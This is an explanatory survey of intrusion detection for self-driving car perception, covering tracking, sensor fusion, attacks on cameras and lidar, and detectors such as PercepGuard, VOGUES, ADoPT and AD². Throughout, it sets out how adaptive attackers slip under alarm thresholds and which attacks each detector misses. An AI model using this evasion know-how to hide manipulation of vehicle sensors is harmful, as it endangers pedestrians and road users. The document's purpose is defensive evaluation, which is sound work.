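# Telling attacks from natural noise in intrusion detection for self-driving cars

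## How a self-driving car perceives, and where an intrusion detector sits

A self-driving car uses sensor data about the road to choose its steering, speed and braking. An intrusion detector monitors the car's data and behaviour and raises an alarm when they suggest that somebody is deliberately manipulating them. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes the usual design. The designer records normal driving and builds a model of it, and the detector then computes a score between 0 and 1 for how far the car's current data depart from the model. A score above a preset threshold raises the alarm. The detector needs no description of an attack, so it can catch one that nobody has seen before. But it needs an accurate description of normal driving, which includes many errors, such as dirty lenses, missing frames and people the software fails to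 detect. An attacker can hide behind these errors, so anyone building or judging a detector needs to know how much they can conceal.

### One pedestrian, from the camera to a track

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of the car. A camera takes a picture. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A radar works similarly with radio waves, and gives less detail but measures speed directly. The picture goes to an object detector, a neural network that draws a bounding box (a rectangle) around each thing it recognises and attaches a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score.

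In the standard design, the object detector processes each image separately. Its output doesn't link a pedestrian in one frame to the same pedestrian in the last, and without that link the car has no speed or heading for them. So the software keeps a track for each object, made up of the sequence of its bounding boxes and an estimate of its motion. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe "tracking by detection", which builds tracks from frame-by-frame boxes, as the most common approach in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, a paper about an attack on this tracking software.

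The tracker first has to decide which new box belongs to which track. It extends each track to the present frame, which gives a predicted box, and measures how well each new box overlaps with the prediction. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU. In the form that *Simple online and real-time tracking with occlusion handling* (2021) uses, it is

IoU = area of overlap / (area of box A + area of box B − area of overlap)

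The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one sits 10 pixels to the side of the other, their overlap is 3,000 square pixels, their union is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. At 21 pixels the IoU falls to 0.31, and at 22 to 0.29. The tracker in *Deep Similarity Metric Learning for Real-Time Pedestrian Tracking* (2018) accepts a match only above 0.3, so the pedestrian would keep their track at 21 pixels but lose it at 22. When there are several boxes and several tracks, trackers commonly use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best overall pairing.

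Some boxes and some tracks go unmatched. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes a deliberately simple tracker in which an unmatched box starts a new track, which stays provisional until further detections confirm it. This keeps a one-frame false detection from becoming an object. The tracker keeps an unmatched track for a set number of frames, then deletes it. Bewley and colleagues set that number to one, partly because their motion model predicts badly over longer gaps; the 2018 tracker makes a track inactive after two predictions without a match. These are research trackers, and driving software can use more evidence than the overlap between boxes. Version 2.5 of Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, could also use three-dimensional position and image patches. But every tracker needs a rule for when to drop an unmatched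 track, and that rule matters for security because it determines how many frames a pedestrian can go undetected before the tracker drops them.

### The Kalman filter loop

Once a box has found its track, the tracker has two opinions about where the pedestrian is: the prediction and the new detection. Neither is exact. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, combines them. It predicts the new state from the old one, takes the difference between the measurement and the prediction (the residual), and corrects the prediction by a fraction of that difference. The fraction is the gain. In one dimension

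gain = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. A noisy object detector means a large R and a small gain, so the filter leans on its prediction.

In an invented example, the track has the pedestrian 2.00 metres from the kerb, walking away from it at 1.5 metres per second, and frames arrive ten times a second. The filter predicts that the pedestrian will be at 2.15 metres in the next frame. The new box puts the pedestrian at 2.35 metres, so the residual is 0.20. With P = 0.01 and R = 0.03 square metres, the gain is 0.25, and the corrected position is 2.15 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 2.20 metres. A real tracker does this for several quantities together. Bewley and colleagues use the box's horizontal and vertical position, area and aspect ratio, plus the rates of change of the first three. If the next frame contains no matching box, there is no residual,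 and the filter keeps its predicted position without correcting it.

The residual is a natural choice for an anomaly signal, a quantity that should stay small or consistent when nothing is wrong, because the filter already computes it. Whether a residual of 0.20 metres is small depends on the noise. Here the expected spread of the residual, the square root of P + R, is also 0.20 metres, so this frame is ordinary.

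### From tracks to the brakes

The car is now tracking a pedestrian with its camera, and its lidar or radar has usually detected the pedestrian too. Sensor fusion combines the information from these sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in computer security), distinguish two designs. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting the lidar points onto the camera image before any network detects objects. Late fusion detects objects separately for each sensor and then pairs the results, for instance by projecting the lidar's box into the image and checking that its IoU with the camera's box exceeds a threshold.

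The remaining stages turn the picture of the road into movement. In the documentation of Apollo 3.0, an old release whose outline is still standard, a prediction module predicts where each obstacle will go, a routing module picks the lanes that lead to the destination, a planning module chooses the car's path and timing, and a control module issues throttle, brake and steering commands. If the pedestrian's predicted path crosses the car's planned one, the planner slows the car. Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the one before it being correct.

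Tracking and fusion are meant to make that assumption tolerable. According to Jha and colleagues, the Kalman filter accounts for movement between frames and smooths out the errors of object detectors, whose boxes are only approximate. They describe tracking as redundancy in time and fusion as redundancy in space. If the camera misses a pedestrian for a moment, the pedestrian can persist in the track or in the lidar data, and the car keeps driving as it would have without the miss.

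This smoothing works best on errors that are brief, confined to one sensor, and equally likely in either direction. The Kalman filter ordinarily assumes that measurement errors average zero, but an attacker's errors don't have to. Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, drew on 121 papers to trace how sensor attacks pass through the whole pipeline. They found that tracking can turn an error that appears in only some frames into a continuous one, and that prediction can carry a position error forward in time. In their example, an attacker adds a fake vehicle to the lidar data. Placing it right in front of the car is hard with current equipment, but a moving fake at medium range can be enough to make the planner brake hard, because the prediction module may extend the fake's path into the car's.

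Smoothing also makes the car harder to monitor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) observes that fusion hides a sensor's degradation without identifying which sensor is at fault. An intrusion detector that reads the fused output may therefore miss much of the evidence, while one that reads the raw boxes gets all of it along with the noise.

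### Where an attack enters and what it does

An attacker can change the physical scene without touching the car. If someone puts a sticker on a traffic sign, for example, the camera still records the sign accurately, and the error arises in the object detector. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, exclude such attacks from their survey of sensor hardware because the attacks don't exploit a weakness in the sensor.

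An attacker can also target the sensor itself. A sensor converts light, sound or radio energy into an electrical signal, amplifies and filters that signal, and turns it into numbers. Each step has physical limits. Very strong light saturates an optical sensor, and some microphones respond to modulated laser light as though it were sound. Xiao and colleagues call these responses "out-of-band" because they lie outside what the designer meant the sensor to measure. They conclude that no common feature of such systems, including fusion, defends against them completely.

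An attacker can also alter data inside the vehicle, after a sensor has measured correctly. Jha and colleagues assume an attacker who modifies the camera's images on their way to the driving computer. Tsai and colleagues consider changes to the perception software, and add a check in which the car computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model files and compares it with a stored one. Noise causes this check little trouble, because rain and glare do not alter files. Most research, however, concerns attacks through the scene or the sensor. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 manipulate the input to perception in one of these two ways.

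Whatever the route, the list of perceived objects ends up missing a real object, containing one that doesn't exist, or giving a real object the wrong position or class. For the pedestrian at the kerb, disappearing from the list is the obvious danger, but a wrong position can do the same harm, because the car has no reason to slow if the pedestrian's track drifts back towards the pavement. An invented pedestrian makes the car brake unnecessarily with traffic behind it.

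All of these effects also occur without an attacker. For the purposes of intrusion detection, a fault is an error that no adversary caused. Possenti and colleagues use the word about as broadly, for fog and stray reflections as well as dead pixels. The attacks below come from the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The faults come from Possenti and colleagues, except the last, which Jha and colleagues report.

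| Effect | An attack that can cause it | A fault that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Object hidden | Laser pulses that mask its lidar returns | A highly absorptive surface that sends back no lidar echo |
| Object invented | Laser pulses that add false lidar points | Radio reflections that give the radar a ghost target |
| Object misplaced | A printed patch that shifts the camera's box | Sensor alignment that drifts with vibration or heat |
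| Object misclassified | A sticker on a traffic sign | An ordinary mistake by the object detector |

### Watching the bus and watching the road

A large literature on automotive intrusion detection concerns the car's internal network instead. A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, which exchange messages over a shared line called the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Its designers gave it no cryptographic protection, so an attacker who takes over one unit can send arbitrary messages to the rest. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) notes that the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, R155, and the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 now treat intrusion detection as an essential complement to other security controls.

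*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) sorts detectors for the bus by whether they use the timing and order of messages, their content, or both. Timing is enough to catch many attackers who add forged messages to the traffic. It fails against a masquerade, in which the attacker silences a legitimate unit and sends false messages in its name at the normal rate.

None of this covers the pedestrian. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) assesses 150 papers on CAN security and expressly excludes attacks on a car's external sensors by devices that are not connected to the bus. Jha and colleagues make the opposite choice, assuming a protected CAN bus and attacking the camera feed. The division is not always clear, however. Two of the detectors that Koltai and colleagues tested reconstruct the physical signals inside the messages and flag values that are inconsistent with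 each other, which comes close to monitoring the car's motion.

The detectors discussed here check perception and motion by comparing what the car's systems report with what physics and the car's own commands allow. Akowuah and Kong's 2021 survey, *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, places the detector beside the control loop, where it receives the sensor readings, the commands to the actuators (the motors and brakes), or both. If the satellite receiver reports a stationary car while the car is rolling downhill, the readings break a physical law and the detector can raise an alarm. A perception detector applies the same reasoning to boxes and tracks, for example by checking whether a pedestrian appears to jump three metres between frames.

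Cryptography can block some attacks on a car's perception, but not those that corrupt the measurement itself. Message authentication lets a receiver verify which unit sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. That would close the route that Jha and colleagues use, since the camera feed they describe carries no signature. It doesn't help when a lidar has measured a false echo, because the distance is already wrong when the lidar signs and sends it. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) go further in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, holding that no digital mechanism can help once somebody has manipulated the signal before digitization. This is right about encryption but too strong about software in general. In their own example, software can notice when the satellite receiver and the odometer disagree about how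 fast the car's position is changing, which they take to indicate that one of the two sensors is either faulty or under attack.

### The same output from a fault and an attack

The central difficulty is that an attack and natural noise can have the same effect on the output of perception. Suppose the pedestrian's box vanishes for five frames and then comes back. Glare, an awkward pose or tampering with the camera feed can each cause this, and the intrusion detector has no independent record of the cause. A threshold strict enough to flag every such gap will raise alarms on ordinary drives, while one loose enough to ignore them leaves room for an attacker who keeps to gaps of that length. Jha and colleagues list being disguised as sensor noise among the requirements for a successful attack, and Zhang and colleagues rate the intensity of errors on a scale whose lowest grade includes errors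 indistinguishable from benign faults. Engineers have monitored sensor readings and commands for equipment failure for decades, as Akowuah and Kong acknowledge, but that work deals with random faults, not with an attacker who knows the threshold and can fit errors to it.

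## Choosing signals from what the car perceives

When a pedestrian's bounding box vanishes for five frames, the cause could be glare or an attack, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which. Most intrusion detectors for perception therefore use a consistency check, which compares two sources or properties that should agree, such as an object's class and the way it moves. To stay hidden, an attacker has to corrupt both sides in matching ways, which is harder than corrupting one. But ordinary errors can also trigger these checks, and the errors that do so differ from check to check. Each check also misses some attacks, usually because they remove what it would compare or change both sides alike.

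### An object's class against its motion

In the standard design, the object detector classifies an object by its appearance, and the tracker follows its bounding box without checking whether it moves as that class should. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, which makes this check. It is meant to detect misclassification attacks, such as a pattern on the back of a car that makes the software in the car behind report a person and brake hard on a highway.

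PercepGuard works out the class a second time without using the image. Its input is the track, which consists of the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre and the box's height and width in each frame. A recurrent neural network takes in these four numbers frame by frame and updates an internal state, so the probability it outputs for each class depends on the whole sequence. If the most probable class differs from the one the object detector gave, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The method works because the shape and movement of boxes differ between classes. The box of a car ahead is wide and tends to stay near the centre of the picture, while a pedestrian's box is narrow and slides towards the edge as the self-driving car passes.

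This comparison has no threshold to adjust, so the false positive rate is the network's error rate on genuine tracks. On BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam video from the United States, it was about 5% of tracks. The errors come from real objects that move like something else. When the car turns at a junction, for example, a pedestrian standing on the pavement sweeps across the picture much as a crossing car would if the camera were still. The rate is higher on unfamiliar data, rising to 17% of tracks when Man and colleagues trained the network on simulated driving and tested it on BDD100K.

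They also found that accuracy levels off after four or five frames, and they calculate that a system running at 30 frames per second could therefore decide within 0.17 seconds. But their videos ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered nearly a second of movement. A pedestrian hardly moves in 0.17 seconds, so a builder should measure the delay again at the car's real frame rate.

To test attacks, the researchers digitally added patches to the videos to make cars be misclassified as people. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of the successful misclassifications when the attacker didn't try to evade it. They then tried an adaptive attacker, who knows about PercepGuard and optimises the patch to fool the object detector and evade PercepGuard at the same time. In images 416 pixels across, the true positive rate was 98.74% for patches 20 pixels across, 90.33% for 40 pixels and 85.67%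 for 60 pixels. The rate fell to 42% when they let the attacker alter over half of the picture, as a very powerful projector might.

The adaptive attacker succeeds because a camera only measures motion relative to the car it is mounted on. Suppose one car follows another at 30 miles per hour. The front car hardly moves in the picture, so the attacker only has to change its box from wide to narrow. A pedestrian standing in front of a stopped car would also produce a narrow box that stays still. The car's own speed distinguishes the two cases, since no pedestrian can keep pace with a car at 30 miles per hour. Man and colleagues therefore added the car's velocity and the object's relative velocity to the network's inputs, and the true positive rate against the adaptive attacker with 60-pixel patches rose to 99.35%.

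That recovery is probably real, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 85.67% comes from BDD100K, and the 99.35% from a dataset that the researchers made in the Carla driving simulator to obtain the velocities. On the Carla data, the false positive rate was about 8% of tracks, with or without the extra inputs. The paper's headline result, a 5% false positive rate with a 99% true positive rate, therefore combines figures from two datasets. Tests in which the simulated attacker also falsified other sensors support the explanation better. Falsifying the lidar's relative velocity lowered the true positive rate only to 97.88%, since the network can infer relative motion from the changing size of the box. Falsifying the car's speed sensor lowered it to 85.26%, and falsifying both lowered it to 72.74%. Most of the added protection depends on one speed reading, which is a good reason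 to monitor the car's own motion too.

Man and colleagues also tried the attacks on real roads and in a parking garage. They showed pictures of people and stop signs, as well as optimised patches, using either a 40-inch monitor mounted on the back of a pickup truck or a projector in the car behind it. People drove both vehicles, and the researchers ran PercepGuard on the dashcam video afterwards. It detected 43 of 45 attack instances. Both misses involved pictures of people while the vehicles moved at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The result is encouraging for attacks of this size, but the optimised patches corresponded to the 20-pixel ones, which PercepGuard had nearly always caught in simulation. The larger patches that it missed more often in simulation would have needed a display of about 120 inches.

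A later design replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a score. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) computes one set of class probabilities from appearance and another from motion, and measures how far apart they are. If *a* is the probability of a class from appearance and *m* its probability from motion, the score is

E = sum over all classes of (m − a) × ln(m / a)

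Suppose appearance gives 0.9 for "person" and 0.1 for "car". The score E is 0.08 if motion gives 0.8 and 0.2, and 2.5 if motion gives 0.2 and 0.8. The paper sets the alarm threshold at 0.2 to keep the false positive rate below 5%. If motion gives 0.7 and 0.3, E is 0.27, so uncertainty can set off an alarm even when appearance and motion both favour "person".

In the paper's plots, benign scores sit around 0.05, and a successful patch raises them to between 0.6 and 0.9 for as long as it works. A genuine vehicle that brakes sharply causes a brief bump that touches or slightly crosses the 0.2 threshold. Scores for bicycles and pedestrians overlap with those for attacks more than scores for buses and trucks do, because bicycles and pedestrians move more erratically. When an attacker optimised the patch directly against the score, the score hovered around the threshold, and 16.9% of the misclassified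 objects got past the defence.

None of these methods can help when an object has disappeared, because without a box there is no track to classify. Man and colleagues acknowledge that PercepGuard does not apply to attacks that remove objects.

### An object's parts and surroundings

A bounding box describes a pedestrian only crudely. To detect attacks on tracking, VOGUES (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) also uses a pose estimator, a network that locates an object's parts. VOGUES assembles these parts into objects and pairs them one-to-one with the boxes and tracks that the car is using. If an attack drags a pedestrian's box towards the pavement while the pedestrian's shoulders and legs remain in the road, the pairing fails. A recurrent network also checks that the parts behave consistently over time.

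Across physical and digital tests, VOGUES had an average true positive rate of 96.78% and a false positive rate of 3.29%. Muller and colleagues report that an adaptive attacker needs perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier tracking attacks. Evasion is therefore harder, but the ratio doesn't measure how often such attacks would be detected, and an attacker with a large surface to perturb may still reach that strength. Occlusion is the most likely natural problem. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the pose estimator has only the upper body to match. If the pose estimator and the object detector both miss the pedestrian, there is nothing to pair.

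PhySense, a system by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), uses more evidence: an object's fixed attributes, its behaviour and its relations to other objects. It combines these in a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels all the objects in a scene jointly. Each object's label depends on its own evidence and on the labels of the objects connected to it, within a frame and across frames. The model can therefore suggest the true class as well as reject a false one. Performance dropped slightly when objects blocked each other from view. On repeated test drives with and without PhySense, the vehicle's paths differed by less than three centimetres on average along each axis, so the system barely affected ordinary driving.

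*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency* proposes a newer, competing method and compares it with PhySense. With small projected patches on nuScenes, another public driving dataset, PhySense corrected 72.8% of the misclassified objects, and the newer method corrected 83.5%.

Checks on an object's surroundings are most useful when they also track changes over time. Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with SCEME, an earlier detector that judges whether each object fits the other objects and the background in a single frame. A "person" in the middle of the picture could be someone crossing in front of a stopped car or a disguised car ahead of a moving one, and one frame doesn't contain enough information to tell which. SCEME's performance also varied with the number of objects in view, while PercepGuard's stayed about the same.

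This approach is naturally weak on scenes that are real but unusual. PercepGuard flagged the pictures of stop signs on the pickup truck because stop signs don't travel down the road. A maintenance lorry carrying a real stop sign breaks the same rule.

### A missing box against the pixels beneath it

Detecting a hidden pedestrian requires evidence that the pedestrian is still there. Xu, Deng and Zhang, in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, get this evidence from the image. Their method picks out keypoints, small distinctive features such as corners, inside an object's box. It uses the relative motion of the car and the object to predict where those points will appear in the next frame, then measures the average distance between the predicted and observed points. A small distance means that the object is probably still in place, so the method reports a hidden obstacle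 if the box disappears and a misclassification if the object's class changes.

This covers PercepGuard's largest blind spot, but in an ordinary misdetection, too, a real object is visible in the image and the object detector has drawn no box around it. Because the keypoints match well in both cases, no threshold on the distance between them can separate a pedestrian the detector missed from one an attacker hid. The builder has to use another signal, such as how long the object goes undetected compared with the detector's normal misses.

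Xu and colleagues report a 99.5% success rate in simulated driving without fog. In fog, their method, PercepGuard and a third detector all had a success rate of zero, because the boxes flickered and the keypoints became hard to extract. The simulated attacks also suited the method, because they changed the positions and classes inside the driving software but left intact the camera image, which the method assumes is correct. The researchers also tested physical patches with a small ground robot, but these too left the surrounding keypoints usable.

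Lidar is another way to look for the missing object. Man and colleagues suggest using it to confirm what the camera reports, which assumes that the attacker does not control both sensors at once.

### One vision task against another

A self-driving car often runs several networks on the same image. One may draw boxes around objects while another performs instance segmentation, which marks the exact pixels that belong to each object. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare the two. They count a detection as consistent if both networks report an object with the same label and if the two locations overlap with an IoU above a set value, such as 50%. The number of consistent detections, divided by the number of objects that one network found, gives a score for that network. The overall consistency score C is the harmonic mean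 of the two:

C = 2 × C_det × C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

Take an invented street scene in which the object detector finds ten objects, the segmentation network finds eight, and seven of them match. Then C_det is 7/10 = 0.70, C_seg is 7/8 = 0.875, and

C = 2 × 0.70 × 0.875 / (0.70 + 0.875) = 0.78

Doubling the matches and dividing by all the detections gives the same result, 14/18 = 0.78. If an attack floods the object detector with false boxes, so that it reports 40 objects and only five match, the score drops to 10/48, or 0.21. If an attack only hides one pedestrian from the object detector, leaving nine boxes, eight segmented objects and six matches, the score is 12/17, or 0.71. An intrusion detector that uses a single score for the whole image would easily catch the flood but could well miss the hidden pedestrian, which may matter far more.

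The formula is also coarse on a quiet road. If each network finds one vehicle, but one labels it a car and the other a truck, there are no matches and the score is 0. It would be better to keep the result for each object, perhaps weighted by how close the object is to the self-driving car's path, than to rely on one number per image.

For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 clean images from BDD100K, six object detection models and five segmentation models. They attacked each of the eleven models with a standard method that adjusts every pixel slightly, over 40 steps, to increase the model's errors. This produced eleven attacked copies of the image set, which they used to test all 30 pairings of a detection model with a segmentation model.

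They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. All 30 pairs scored above 85%, most above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. The AUC describes separation across all thresholds, but a builder has to choose one. Chen and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms on clean images, while 0.2 would let attacks through.

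The best pairs were models with similar architectures. An attack on one of them usually damages the other too, but in a different way. In one such pair, an attack on the object detector made both networks detect nonexistent objects, but the number, size and labels of these objects differed between the networks. When the models had little in common, the second network often kept working normally, and the scores of clean and attacked images were closer together. The usual advice to pick diverse models for redundancy therefore doesn't apply to this signal, at least for attacks that cause chaotic outputs.

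Clean images score below 1 because the two networks make different mistakes. The object detectors scored about 29 to 32 on clean images and the segmentation models about 20 to 21 in mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure on which a perfect model scores 100. The segmentation models were trained on 7,000 images and the object detectors on 70,000. Differences in architecture cause more disagreement, and one segmentation model reported many extra objects even on clean images. The average clean score for one pair of models with different architectures was 0.91, so an attack could go unnoticed if it causes no more disagreement than the models' own errors do.

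Chen and colleagues also optimised an attack to fool both networks and make their outputs agree. It raised the average score of attacked images from about 0.1 to 0.52, and the AUC was still 0.95 when they put nearly all the weight on agreement. But this attack ruined both networks' output across the whole image, and an attacker who wants to hide one pedestrian from both would need to change much less of it. In a physical test, a printed stop sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still recognised the sign and the car's computer logged an alert.

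The two networks share a camera, and the check can't reveal a problem that affects both in the same way. If someone displays an ordinary photograph of a person on a screen, both networks may correctly recognise a person in it. The two vision tasks would then agree, even though the class wouldn't match the motion.

### Lidar points against earlier frames and shadows

Lidar measures where surfaces are, which allows more direct physical checks. ADoPT, which Cho and colleagues describe in *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems*, looks for objects that don't appear in earlier frames. It creates a synthetic frame by shifting points from earlier frames to where they should be now, then merges it with the current one. The DBSCAN algorithm groups nearby points into clusters. ADoPT discards every cluster that contains synthetic points, since those match something seen earlier, and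 treats any remaining cluster as a fake object.

DBSCAN has settings for how many points make a cluster and how far apart neighbouring points may lie. The best values depend on the attack. A short distance works best for detecting a dense group of injected points, and a longer one works best for a few scattered points.

| Injected points | Points needed for a cluster | Distance setting | False positive rate | True positive rate |
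|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (a fake pedestrian) | 17 | 0.25 | 4.5% | 95.2% |
| Sparse | 9 | 0.75 | 9.3% | 85.4% |

Cho and colleagues chose each pair of settings by finding the point closest to no false positives and no missed attacks. But a builder can't know in advance which attack a car will face, and picking the dense settings gives up some performance against sparse attacks. Running both pairs of settings side by side would raise alarms on between 9.3% and 13.8% of the same benign data, depending on how often the false alarms coincide. The selection rule also weights false alarms and missed attacks equally, which is questionable when nearly all driving is benign.

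Real objects can lack a history too. A child who runs out from behind a van produces a cluster of points where there were none before, and the car must not dismiss those points as fake. ADoPT mostly misses attacks that place fake points beside a real object. DBSCAN then merges the two, and the combined cluster still matches one seen earlier. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the perception software treated a fake car as part of the genuine vehicle next to it. They argue that this hardly affects driving, because the car has to avoid the genuine vehicle anyway. That argument is reasonable if the vehicle is already in the way, but weaker if it is parked at the kerb and the fake points extend it into the lane. ADoPT also checks only for new clusters, and an attack that removes points leaves no unexplained cluster to find.

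Shadow and occlusion checks use the fact that a laser pulse normally stops at the first solid surface, so there should be a region without echoes behind a real object. Suppose the lidar sits 2 metres above a flat road and an object 1.5 metres tall stands 10 metres away. A beam that just clears the top of the object drops half a metre over those 10 metres, so it reaches the ground 40 metres from the car. The lidar should receive no echoes from the 30 metres of road behind the object. If it does, the object is probably fake. Man and colleagues mention such checks as a defence that works only for lidar.

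The same geometry could in principle expose a hidden object, which would leave a shadow on the road with nothing visible to cast it. Ordinary materials make both checks less reliable. Laser light passes through glass and wire fences, so a real object can have echoes behind it, and a dark or wet road may return no echo, which looks like a shadow. A fake object is also hard to expose where the lidar would receive no echoes anyway, such as in front of open sky or inside the shadow of a real truck.

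### Raw images when there are no boxes

Nearly all of these checks need boxes, tracks or lidar clusters. An end-to-end driving model may not provide them, since it uses a single trained network to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AD²* when explaining why detectors such as PercepGuard don't suit these models. They propose a separate network, also called AD², that uses only the camera images.

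AD² takes the images from three overlapping cameras at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. It compresses each image into 64 numbers. One part of the network compares the three views with each other, and another compares the present moment with the one before. A final layer labels the input as benign or as one of three attacks. The attacks are a blur like the one sound waves can cause in a stabilised camera, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes that produce ghost objects.

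Blurring the images about twice a second on a simulated route cut the driving score of the end-to-end model Transfuser from 100 to 36, which shows the need for a detector like AD². In the detection test, AD² labelled all 4,450 samples correctly, including the 1,780 benign ones. It is small, with 1.1 million parameters.

However, the perfect score is weak evidence that AD² can detect unfamiliar attacks. Sahu and colleagues trained and tested it on the same three attacks, using different routes in the same simulator. They also tried to detect attacked images as departures from normal ones, without training on any attacks. The blurred images separated partly from the clean ones, but the other two kinds were thoroughly mixed in with them. AD² has therefore learned to recognise three known patterns, and lacks the main advantage of anomaly detection, which is the chance of catching new attacks.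 The attacker in these experiments also didn't know about AD². Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it would require very precise sound or radio signals, but they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

Even if all 1,780 benign samples were independent, seeing no false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. The samples were taken one second apart along one route, so they are far from independent, and the true rate could be higher. On a real car, a smeared lens would make one camera's images inconsistent with those of its neighbours, and a pothole could blur a frame. Both effects resemble what the network was trained to classify as an attack.

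Without boxes and tracks, the defender also can't tie an alarm to a particular object or apply simple physical limits, such as the top speed of somebody on foot. PercepGuard flags an object whose class doesn't fit its motion, so an engineer can replay the track and judge whether the alarm was reasonable. AD² flags a whole set of images and gives a likely type of attack, but no location, so it is harder to tell whether the problem lies in the car's path or in an irrelevant patch of sky.

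One remedy is to run an ordinary object detector and tracker alongside the end-to-end model, only for monitoring. This takes more computing power, and it monitors a different network from the one that drives the car. A patch optimised against the driving model might not affect the extra detector, so its boxes and tracks would look normal while the car swerved. A driving model that produces boxes as a by-product is easier to monitor, provided that its driving decisions depend on those boxes.

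The table sets out the choices. Some of the natural causes come from the experiments above, and others follow from how the check works.

| Signal | Natural cause of false alarms | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Class against motion (PercepGuard) | Real objects that move unusually; sharp braking; a turning camera car | Hidden objects; a false class whose motion is plausible, especially at walking pace |
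| Object parts against boxes (VOGUES) | Parts hidden behind other objects | Objects that both the pose estimator and the object detector miss |
| Attributes and relations of objects (PhySense) | Occlusion; real but unusual scenes | False objects that suit the scene and behave normally |
| Keypoints against a missing or changed box | Ordinary misdetections; fog | Attacks that also disturb the keypoints |
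| Object detection against segmentation | Different mistakes by two imperfect networks; few objects in view | Errors that both networks share; one hidden object in a busy scene |
| Lidar clusters against earlier frames (ADoPT) | Real objects that come into view suddenly | Fake points beside a real object; removed points |
| Lidar shadows | Glass, fences, and dark or wet surfaces | Fake objects where no echoes would return anyway |
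| Raw images (AD²) | Dirty lenses and ordinary blur | Attacks missing from the training data; adaptive attackers, whom its designers did not test |

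## Choosing signals from how the car moves and is controlled

PercepGuard is better at telling a disguised car from a real pedestrian when it also uses the self-driving car's speed, but it loses that advantage if an attacker falsifies the speed sensor's reading. So the speed reading also needs to be checked, which can be done by comparing it with the car's commands. If the control software has commanded hard braking and the reported speed stays the same, something is wrong with the brakes, the speed sensor or the data passing between them.

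Detectors of this kind use a physical model to predict the car's next state from its last state and its commands. The anomaly signal is the residual, the difference between that prediction and the sensor readings. An attacker who falsifies a sensor has to keep the readings close to the prediction to avoid an alarm. How close depends largely on the model's accuracy, because the alarm threshold has to allow for the model's errors.

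### One prediction and one residual

The usual starting point is the bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, write it like this:

β = arctan(lr × tan δ / (lf + lr))

rate of change of x = v × cos(ψ + β)

rate of change of y = v × sin(ψ + β)

rate of change of ψ = (v / lr) × sin β

rate of change of v = a

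Here x and y are the car's position, ψ is its heading and v its speed. The commands are the steering angle δ and the acceleration a. lf and lr are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, and β is the angle between the car's heading and the direction its centre of mass is moving in.

A hypothetical car has 2.8 metres between its axles and its centre of mass halfway between them. It travels at a steady 10 metres per second with its front wheels turned 2 degrees to the left, so β is 1 degree and the car turns by about 7.1 degrees per second. After one second, the model predicts it will be 9.96 metres ahead of its starting point and 0.80 metres to the left. If the satellite receiver measures 1.20 metres to the left, the sideways residual is 0.40 metres.

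That could be an attack on the receiver. But if the steering were slightly out of adjustment and the wheels were really at 3 degrees, the car would be 1.19 metres to the left, and the receiver's reading would be correct. A steering error of one degree therefore explains almost the whole residual. A builder who knows that such errors are common has to set the threshold above 0.40 metres, and an attacker can then shift the reported position by that much without raising an alarm.

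### From control invariants to SAVIOR

In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018), Choi, Lee and colleagues introduced the term "control invariants" for relationships between a vehicle's commands and its state that should hold whenever it is working normally. They derived these by modelling the vehicle's physical properties, its control algorithm and the laws of physics together, and inserted the resulting check into the vehicle's control program. They applied the check to eleven robotic vehicles, including four- and six-rotor drones and a ground rover, and it detected false sensor readings, false motor signals and altered controller parameters with very little extra computing.

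Their invariants are linear, meaning that the next state is a fixed matrix times the present state, plus another fixed matrix times the commands. Quinonez and colleagues object that real vehicles don't behave this way. In the bicycle model, for instance, sideways movement depends on speed times the sine of an angle, which no fixed pair of matrices can reproduce at every speed and heading.

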